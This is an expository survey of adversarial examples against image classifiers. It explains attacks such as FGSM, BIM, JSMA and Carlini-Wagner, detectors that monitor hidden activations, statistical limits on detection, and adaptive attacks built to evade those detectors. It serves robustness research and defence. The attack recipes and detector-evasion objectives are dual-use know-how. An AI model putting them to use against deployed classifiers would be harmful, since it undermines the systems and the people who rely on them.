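# Separating adversarial examples from natural inputs by a network's hidden activations

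## Hidden activations, adversarial examples and four standard attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered version a gibbon. The term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that images made to mislead one network often mislead others, even those with different layers or training data. More than a decade of work has not removed the problem. NIST, the US standards institute, still describes AI systems as vulnerable to attack and counts evasion, the class that includes adversarial examples, among the most widely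 studied kinds of attack. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that small changes to an input can mislead most networks of this type.

Some proposed defences leave the classifier unchanged and monitor its hidden activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between the pixels and the label. These defences are meant to detect adversarial examples by their unusual activations, even when the image looks ordinary. Whether they can depends on how much the activations of adversarial examples overlap with those of clean inputs (natural inputs that nobody has altered).

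### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey image and three for each pixel of a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron does a small calculation: it multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With $h_0 = x$ for the input, layer $i$ computes

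$$h_i = \sigma(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\sigma$ is the fixed function. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Most experiments on this subject use convolutional networks, whose early layers apply the same few weights to every small patch of the image.

The network's last layer of weights produces one score per class, called a logit. $Z(x)$ is the vector of logits, in the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then gives the input the label with the largest value.

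A loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. Most attacks use similar methods, but hold $\theta$ fixed and adjust $x$ instead.

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced the term activation trace for the record of a network's internal state. For a set of neurons $N$, the activation trace of an input $x$, written $\alpha_N(x)$, is the vector of those neurons' activations when the network processes $x$. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to compute the activations anyway. Researchers choose $N$ differently. Kim and colleagues counted 320 neurons in a five-layer network for handwritten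 digits and 2,208 in a twelve-layer network for small colour photographs, and they sometimes used all of them and sometimes a single layer. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) used only the last hidden layer. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) computed a separate number at every layer. A trace means little on its own, so the detectors all compare it with the traces of training images.

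A slight change to the input can flip the output of even a very small network. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network to compute the logical AND of its two inputs, with every value rounded to 0 or 1. The network had two hidden neurons and one output, so its activation trace is a pair of numbers. On the input (1, 0.37) it gave 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. On (1, 0.43) it gave 0.95, which rounds to 1, although the correct answer was still 0 because 0.43 rounds to 0.

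### What counts as a small change

Suppose a classifier labels a clean input $x$ correctly. An adversarial example $x'$ is an input close to $x$ that a person would still put in the same class but the network labels differently. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label $t$, which is harder.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. Studies of detection therefore often include noisy images among the inputs that a detector should not flag.

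The literature uses three distances to measure how close $x'$ is to $x$. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. Two changes can be ordered differently depending on the distance used. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 grey pixels, with values scaled here from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1, an $L_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $L_0$ distance of 784. Turning sixteen black pixels white gives 1, 4 and 16 respectively, so this change is larger by $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ but smaller by $L_0$. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three distances, do not claim that any of them matches human perception exactly.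 The attacks below do not all try to keep the same distance small.

### FGSM and BIM: following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from the same 2014 paper as the panda, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". The paper sets out to explain why tiny changes have such large effects, starting with a single neuron that has weights $w$ and $n$ inputs. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input changes the neuron's sum by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the sum shifts most when each pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift is then $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. It grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $m = 0.05$ and 784 pixels, it is about 3.9. Random noise doesn't add up in this way because its contributions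 tend to cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens, and keeps only the signs:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack needs only one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted version, which uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The original attack used $\epsilon = 0.007$ for the panda. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network (one with a different activation function) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

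FGSM is crude, and Carlini and Wagner stress that its inventors designed it for speed rather than to find the smallest change. It is also not guaranteed to fool the network. Kurakin and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Even the smallest step they tried, $\epsilon = 2$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, halved the network's accuracy. Larger steps reduced accuracy little further until $\epsilon$ passed 32, and by then the attack was also destroying the picture's content for human viewers.

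They proposed the basic iterative method, BIM, as a remedy. It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than $\epsilon$ from where it started:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_k, y)\big)\big\}.$$

BIM can adjust its direction as it goes, so it causes more errors with finer changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which later became a more common choice, is similar. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the same kind of repeated FGSM step with a small random displacement added.

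An iterative attack needs a rule for when to stop, and the choice matters for studying activations. Feinman and colleagues split BIM into two versions. BIM-a stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, so the resulting adversarial examples lie just across the boundary between two classes. BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps (Ma and colleagues used 50), continuing well after most images have changed label, and moves the image deep into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network that Feinman and colleagues attacked labelled 0.57% of the images correctly after either attack, but the average $L_2$ change was 0.48 for BIM-a and 2.14 for BIM-b.

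### JSMA: a few influential pixels

FGSM and BIM change nearly every pixel slightly, while the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels. Papernot and colleagues designed JSMA to keep the $L_0$ distance small while making the network predict a chosen label.

At each step the attack computes how every output of the network would respond to every pixel, a table of derivatives known as the Jacobian. From the table it builds a saliency map, which scores pixel $i$ by how much brightening it would raise the target class $t$ and lower the others. In terms of the logits, the score is

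$$S_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\;\Big|\sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|,$$

and it drops to zero if the target's derivative is negative or the sum over the other classes is positive. Few single pixels pass both conditions, so the attack searches for pairs. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, and a second pixel with −0.5 and −6. Each fails alone. Together they come to 4.5 and −5.9, which is what the attacker needs.

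The attack pushes the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the map and repeats. It stops when the network gives the target label, when it reaches a preset limit on altered pixels, or when no pixels are left to change. On MNIST it produced the target label 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

### Carlini and Wagner: the smallest change that still succeeds

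Carlini and Wagner treat the attack as an optimisation problem. They look for the smallest change $\delta$ for which the network gives the target label and the result is still a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward to handle directly, so they replace it with a penalty and minimise

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

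The penalty $f$ is positive while some other class has a higher logit than the target, and falls as the target's logit approaches and then exceeds the others. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too low, the image hardly changes and keeps its label; if it is too high, reducing the penalty dominates the search, which ends with a larger change than needed. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, where larger values produced larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest value that works, using twenty rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

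The confidence setting is $\kappa$. At the default, $\kappa = 0$, the penalty stops falling once the target's logit matches the highest of the others, and from then on the search only shrinks the change. At $\kappa = 5$, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other by 5. Raising $\kappa$ therefore produces a more confident mistake but a bigger change, roughly as adding steps does for BIM.

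The attack has versions for $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. All three succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Some papers, including Ma and colleagues' paper, list the attack as "Opt".

Feinman and colleagues ran all four attacks against their own networks. The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the changes to the images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

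| Attack | How it changes the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step on every pixel | 6.22 | 2.74 | 7.08 |
| BIM-a | small steps until the first error | 2.62 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| BIM-b | small steps, fixed number | 5.37 | 2.14 | 6.56 |
| JSMA | a few pixels, changed fully | 5.00 | 3.45 | 2.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner ($L_0$ version) | optimised, few pixels | 4.71 | 2.70 | 2.37 |

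Every attack reduced the networks' accuracy to about 7% or lower. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to make minimal changes, but its changes look larger than expected in the table because Feinman and colleagues used the version that minimises the number of pixels changed, while the table measures straight-line distance.

These attacks date from 2014 to 2016 and are no longer the hardest test of a network. When *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* appeared in 2022, the mainstream way to measure robustness was AutoAttack, a standardised combination of stronger methods, with PGD and iterative FGSM as baselines. But much of the evidence on hidden activations comes from the older attacks. Kim and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both used FGSM, BIM-a, BIM-b, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, mostly through CleverHans, a public library of ready-made attacks. Ma and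 colleagues say they kept the default settings and did not search for the strongest form of each attack. A high detection score in this literature therefore measures how well a method separates clean images from the output of particular attack programs at particular settings.

### Flagging inputs and judging test sets

One use of activation traces is to flag suspect inputs while a system is running. After the network labels an image, a second program compares the image's activation trace with those of the training data and flags the image if its trace is unusual. Feinman and colleagues, for example, estimated the density of training images of the predicted class around the new image in the last hidden layer, and treated low density as a warning.

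The other use comes from software engineering. Programmers judge a set of tests partly by how much of the code it runs, such as how many of the program's branches it reaches. That measure does not carry over to neural networks, because their behaviour depends on their weights and hardly at all on branches in their code. Coverage criteria for networks count activations instead, such as the share of neurons that at least one test input switches on. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that people who use these criteria expect a network tested more thoroughly in this sense to be more robust. In this setting an adversarial example is a failed test case, and a good criterion should give a test set a higher score for containing some.

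Kim and colleagues used one measure both to detect adversarial examples and to rate test sets. They scored each input by how far its hidden activations are from those of the training data, and rated each test set by the range of scores it covers. If the activations of adversarial and natural inputs overlap, a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. Overlap also means that a test criterion gives no credit for inputs that expose real errors when their activations resemble those of inputs the tester already has.

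### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All the attacks above assume full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights. As usually run, they are designed without regard to any detector, which makes them fixed attacks. An adaptive attack is designed to evade a detector whose workings the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker begins after the defender has fully specified the defence, and can start again if the defender changes it.

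The Carlini-Wagner attack adapts easily, since its objective is a sum and an attacker can add another term. To test their own detector, Ma and colleagues minimised

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell(s(x'))\big),$$

where $\ell(x')$ rewards a wrong label, $s(x')$ is the score on which the detector relies, and $\ell(s(x'))$ penalises scores that look adversarial. The search then looks for an image that is close to the original, fools the classifier and leaves an ordinary-looking trace, all at once. An attacker could also try something simpler and raise $\kappa$, or let BIM run longer, if the detector is good at spotting images near a class boundary.

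Evaluation standards moved towards adaptive attacks early. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers, lists failing to test against an attacker who knows the defence among the flaws that can invalidate a result entirely. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) says that tests with non-adaptive attackers are of very limited use and warns against relying on FGSM alone. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that adaptive testing had become the accepted norm, but that researchers often carried it out incompletely.

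A detector that cannot separate clean images from the output of a fixed attack has failed, since an adaptive attacker can use the same attack. But success on a fixed attack shows only that the detector can catch attackers who are not trying to avoid it. The objection matters less for test sets, because the tester makes the adversarial examples and nobody is trying to hide them from the coverage criterion.

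## What overlap means and how much error it forces

Most detectors reduce an input's hidden activations to a score and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. Clean and adversarial inputs can overlap in this score, in the activations of one layer, or in the activations of all hidden layers together (the activation trace). If they overlapped completely in the whole trace, no detector that relies on activations could tell the two apart. Overlap in a score may only mean that the designer picked the wrong score.

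For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations on the training data average (2, 2). Clean inputs produce (1, 2) or (3, 2), and adversarial examples produce (2, 1) or (2, 3). Every input is exactly 1 away from the average, so a distance score cannot separate the two kinds, even though checking whether the first neuron's activation equals 2 separates them perfectly. Ma and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a normal point and an adversarial point, each surrounded by 50 neighbours. Both points have the same data density around them (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours (0.19). But their own measure, which estimates how many dimensions the neighbours fill, is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

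Activations in one layer can also overlap when those in an earlier layer do not. If a clean image gives a ReLU neuron a sum of −1 and an adversarial image gives it −3, the neuron outputs zero for both. If this happens at every neuron in the layer, no later layer can distinguish the two images, although their activations still differ in the earlier layer.

### Measuring overlap

At a given threshold, a detector has a false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, and a detection rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Suppose a detector gives only three scores, in these proportions:

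| Score | Clean inputs | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% |
| Middle | 20% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 50% |

If the detector flags only high scores, it catches 50% of adversarial examples with a false-positive rate of 10%. If it flags middle scores too, it catches 80%, but the false-positive rate rises to 30%.

AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate plotted against false-positive rate, combines all thresholds into one number. It is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In the table, the AUC is 0.785.

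An AUC near zero means that adversarial and natural inputs overlap little but the score ranks them in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues found such a case with a detector based on the network's uncertainty, measured by how much its outputs vary when neurons are dropped at random. They trained the detector on FGSM images and tested it on images from BIM-b, an attack that pushes images deep into the wrong class. The network was less uncertain about those images than about clean ones, and the AUC was 0.0265. Reversing the score would raise the AUC to about 0.97 but make the detector fail on FGSM images. Against a mixture of the two attacks, adversarial scores would lie on both sides of the clean ones, and the AUC could be close to 0.5 even with little overlap.

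Total variation distance (TV) avoids this problem because it does not depend on a direction or a threshold. For clean inputs with distribution $P$ and adversarial examples with distribution $Q$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities. In words, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes $A$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the table, the difference is largest for the set of middle and high scores, which contains 80% of adversarial examples and 30% of clean inputs, so TV is 0.5.

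TV fixes the best accuracy any detector can reach on equal numbers of both kinds. A detector that flags the set $A$ is right on a share $Q(A)$ of adversarial examples and a share $1-P(A)$ of clean inputs. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Q(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-P(A)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big).$$

The maximum value of the last bracket is TV, so the best accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, or 75% in the table. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated content, gives the same limit as a minimum of $1-\mathrm{TV}$ for the sum of the two error rates. It also gives an upper limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$ on the AUC. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595, and none with a false-positive rate of 5% can catch more than 15% of adversarial examples.

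The true TV between clean and adversarial activations is unknown, and experiments can bound it only from below. If a detector has accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, TV is at least $2a-1$. But low accuracy does not show that TV is small, because the detector may be a poor one. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) makes this point about detecting AI-written student essays, but the mathematics applies to any kind of input. A detector's failure is therefore evidence that its scores for clean and adversarial inputs overlap, but only weak evidence that the activations do.

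Garland also shows that overlap with a small part of the clean population is enough to force false alarms. Suppose 10% of clean inputs come from sources whose distributions are within a TV of 0.05 of the adversarial distribution. Any detector that catches 80% of adversarial examples must then flag at least 75% of the inputs from those sources, which is 7.5% of all clean inputs. In image classification, these inputs might be blurred or unusual photographs, and most false alarms would occur on them.

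### Activations cannot add information

A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot separate clean and adversarial inputs better than the pixels do. To see why, take any rule that flags certain activations. The same rule picks out a set of images, namely those that produce the flagged activations, so a detector working on pixels could achieve exactly the same error rates. The argument also applies to a layer as part of the whole trace, and to a score computed from a layer:

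$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{score}} \le \mathrm{TV}_{\text{layer}} \le \mathrm{TV}_{\text{trace}} \le \mathrm{TV}_{\text{input}}.$$

This is a case of the information-processing lemma. *Limit theorems for eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian for random graphs* (2016) notes that the lemma holds for f-divergences, a family of measures that includes TV. The lemma also implies that if each layer of a network takes its input only from the layer before, no layer can separate the two kinds better than an earlier one.

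Late layers can still be the best place to look for adversarial examples. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap between clean and adversarial activations at five layers of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and found the largest gap at the second-to-last layer. A late layer contains no information that isn't already in the pixels, but a simple statistic can detect a difference there that would require a much more complicated statistic to detect in the pixels.

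In principle, the pixels separate clean from adversarial images almost completely. Suppose a network mislabels 5% of clean images and 95% of adversarial ones, and assume that the attack never changes an image's true class, so that the image alone determines the right label. The set of images the network mislabels has probability 0.05 under the clean distribution and 0.95 under the adversarial one, so TV is at least 0.90. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) prove a looser version of this bound in *DDAD*, with twice the TV in place of the TV. They conclude that an attacker who makes adversarial examples resemble clean data must accept fewer errors from the network.

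A real detector cannot use this set, so that conclusion is less reassuring than it seems. Recognising the set's members requires the correct labels, and a program that could supply them would already be a robust classifier. The bound also applies only to pixels. The activations may lose much of the difference between adversarial and natural inputs, and a score computed from them may lose most of what remains.

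### What an AUC means in false alarms

Papers often report an AUC without the detection rate at a tolerable false-positive rate. A rough conversion is possible if clean and adversarial scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random adversarial score and a random clean one then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

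$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \Phi(d - z), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) - 1.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the clean mean. A 5% false-positive rate corresponds to $z = 1.645$, and a 0.1% rate to $z = 3.09$.

The two AUCs below are the ones Ma and colleagues report for their dimensionality measure on CIFAR-10, against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner respectively.

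| | AUC 0.824 | AUC 0.989 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means ($d$) | 1.32 | 3.26 |
| TV | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Best accuracy on equal numbers | 74% | 95% |
| Detection at 5% false positives | 37% | 95% |
| Detection at 0.1% false positives | 4% | 57% |

Despite an AUC of 0.824, the detector misses nearly two thirds of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. These figures illustrate the conversion and do not estimate how Ma and colleagues' detector would perform. Real scores may not be normally distributed, and detection at very low false-positive rates depends on the extreme clean scores, which have little effect on the AUC. Their negative class also contained both clean and noisy images.

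Even the second detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, then 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reduces the false alarms to about 100, and 36% of alarms are then correct. But the detector catches only 57 attacks and misses 43. Accuracy is misleading here, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of these inputs.

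### Testing a group of inputs

Some defenders test whether a group of inputs as a whole looks different from clean data, which is easier than classifying each input. Suppose adversarial scores are on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than clean ones. TV is then about 0.10, and the best possible accuracy on single inputs is 55%. But if 400 inputs are either all clean or all adversarial, the defender can average their scores. The average varies a twentieth as much as a single score, so the same gap is five standard deviations wide, and the best possible accuracy is over 99%.

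The defender still cannot say much about any one input, because each score is as ambiguous as before. The group result also weakens when fewer of the inputs are adversarial. If only 40 of the 400 are, the gap shrinks to half a standard deviation and the best accuracy falls to about 60%. Restoring the original gap at that proportion would take 40,000 inputs, 100 times as many.

A group of about $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$ inputs is generally enough for reliable detection. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) derives this rule by choosing a set of outcomes that one distribution produces more often than the other, by a margin equal to TV, and measuring the share of the group that falls in it. Random variation in that share shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so in a large enough group it is smaller than the margin.

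Sometimes far fewer inputs are enough. If a tenth of adversarial examples produced activations that no clean input produces, and the rest had the same distribution of activations as clean inputs, TV would again be 0.10. But a group of 50 adversarial examples would contain at least one with these distinctive activations 99.5% of the time, and the defender could identify it. The TV for one input therefore does not determine the TV for a group. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the group's TV that is accurate to within constant factors.

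These calculations assume that the defender knows both distributions. A two-sample test needs only two sets of data, a reference set of clean inputs and the group under suspicion, and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. The usual statistic in work on adversarial examples is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as the Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the reference distribution and $y$ and $y'$ from the suspect one,

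$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The statistic is large when inputs resemble members of their own set more than members of the other. To set a threshold, the test can pool both sets, randomly split the pool into two new sets many times, and recompute the statistic for each split. It flags the group if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean groups.

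Grosse et al. (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied an MMD test to the adversarial inputs themselves rather than to their activations. They counted an attack as confidently detected if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. For a neural network on MNIST, confident detection required groups of 50 FGSM images or 100 JSMA images. An attack on decision trees changed only one pixel on average and escaped detection even in groups of 500. Grosse et al. state that such a test cannot identify the individual inputs an attacker has altered.

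The measurements also show that harmless changes can raise MMD. It was 0.105 between clean training and test images, 0.14 for JSMA images and 0.603 for strong FGSM images. Mirror images of ordinary digits reached 0.306, and images with some pixels sampled out reached 2.159. A high MMD shows that the data have changed, but the cause may be a new camera rather than an attacker.

### The dispute over the power of MMD

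The early success did not carry over to colour photographs. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tried the MMD test, and it usually failed to distinguish adversarial from clean data. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and got the same result, but they argued that the test failed because of how earlier researchers had used it.

Gao and colleagues gave three reasons for the old test's failure. A Gaussian kernel applied to pixels is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are. Earlier researchers had also not tuned the kernel's width, which strongly affects the test's power (the share of adversarial groups it flags). And adversarial examples may not be independent of each other, for instance if an attacker makes several from one photograph, which can push the false-alarm rate above the intended 5%. Gao and colleagues moved the comparison to the activations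 of the second-to-last layer, tuned the kernel and changed the resampling procedure. On all six attacks, with groups of 500, their version had the highest power of the tests they compared. The natural and adversarial distributions did differ, but the old test had failed because the values of its statistic overlapped.

Groups of 500 are large, and *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the improved version on smaller ones. Against PGD images whose pixels were changed by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, it flagged 83% of groups of 50 but only 29% of groups of 10. The paper attributes this weakness to MMD being mainly sensitive to a shift in the average, while the adversarial activations differed from clean ones mostly in their variance. In the paper's plots, the MMD values of clean and adversarial groups largely overlap, but the variance of the activations clearly separates the same groups.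 A test that compared this variance flagged every adversarial group of 10.

An attacker who knows about the variance test can weaken it. When Zhou and colleagues added the test's statistic to the attack's objective, the test's power on groups of 10 dropped from 100% to 19%. A combined test, which also measures how much the activations vary when random noise is added to the image, still flagged 82% of such groups and nearly all groups of 20. This result comes from one type of adaptive attack, and the defender needs several of the attacker's inputs to arrive together.

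Mixing clean images with adversarial ones can also hide an attack. With 40 clean images in each group of 50, the improved MMD test raised an alarm 5% of the time, no more often than it would by chance. The variance test raised an alarm 78% of the time and the combined test 35%. The false-alarm guarantee covers only clean groups that come from the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless shift in the data can also set off their test.

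Group tests do not solve the problem of rare attacks. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and attacks arrive at random, about 95% of groups of 50 contain no adversarial example, and nearly all the others contain just one. The tests are better suited to an attacker who sends many adversarial examples in a short time, or to checking a dataset before training. Waiting for a group to fill also delays the response, and discarding a flagged group throws away its clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid that loss by passing flagged groups through a program that removes the adversarial noise before classifying them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a group test to detect an attack and a single-input detector to identify the adversarial examples, but this brings back the false positives and misses of single-input detection.

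## Why some attacks leave activations close to those of natural inputs

An adversarial image has nearly the same pixels as a clean image of one class, but the network classifies it as another. Somewhere between input and output, its activations must leave the region typical of the first class and move towards the second. Detection is hard when they end up among the activations of natural images. Whether that happens depends on the attack, its settings and the layer the defender observes.

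### How the change grows from layer to layer

In a network's first layers, an altered image produces activations much like those of its original. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) compared which neurons in Caffenet, a network for ImageNet photographs, were active (had an activation above zero) before and after an attack that aimed only to produce a wrong label. Of the first-layer neurons that were active for either image, 94% were active for both. The share fell to 85% in the third layer, 70% in the fifth and 39% in the seventh, the last hidden layer.

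The early overlap is expected because early layers discard little information. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes them as largely invertible, meaning that one can roughly rebuild the picture from their activations. Two pictures that look the same therefore have similar activations there. Later layers mainly keep information that helps to tell classes apart, which the attack changes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that in the last convolutional layer, many adversarial images were far from real images of their original class, and the great majority had moved closer to those of the target class.

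The last hidden layer has to change by a minimum amount. Let $h$ be its activations, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the weights that turn them into the logits of the original class $s$ and the target class $t$. If the original class leads by $m$ on the clean image, and the attacker wants the target class to lead by $\kappa$, then $h$ must move by at least

$$\frac{m+\kappa}{\|w_t - w_s\|}.$$

With $m = 6$ and a weight difference of length 2, the activations must move by 3 to reach the boundary between the two classes, and by 5.5 to reach a lead of 5. This condition concerns only one direction in the layer. Caffenet's last hidden layer has 4,096 neurons, and an attack that targets only the label does not control how the activations move in the other directions, so an image can have a typical lead for its new class and still have an unusual combination of activations.

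### Stopping at the boundary or going on

Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the BIM attack. At each step they estimated how densely training images of the original class and of the wrong class surrounded the digit in the last hidden layer. The original class's density fell as the wrong class's rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. An attack that stops there, such as BIM-a, leaves the image between the two classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack does much the same at its default setting, $\kappa = 0$.

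As an attack pushes an image further past the decision boundary, the image first looks more typical of the wrong class and then less so. Suppose that for natural images of that class, the class's logit leads the next highest by 4 to 12. An adversarial image with a lead of 0 looks ambiguous, and one with a lead of 8 looks ordinary. At 30 it is again unlike any natural image, although the network's confidence is even higher. Such large leads are possible because the logits keep rising along the direction of attack. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits of an MNIST digit as they increased the FGSM step, and found that the logits changed almost linearly and became very extreme.

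Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. They compared each adversarial image with its original on the network's uncertainty over 50 runs with randomly dropped neurons and on the density of training images of the predicted class.

| Attack | More uncertain than the original | Lower density than the original |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-a | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-b | 4.0% | 98.8% |
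| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner ($L_0$ version) | 92.9% | 92.4% |

The network was more uncertain about the adversarial image than the original for only 4% of BIM-b images, compared with at least 74.7% for every other attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that BIM-b probably pushes images well beyond the decision boundary, where dropping half the neurons no longer changes the prediction much. For example, with two classes, if dropout makes the predicted class's logit lead vary between 0 and 4, its probability varies from 0.50 to 0.98. If the lead varies between 12 and 28, a wider range, the probability stays above 0.9999.

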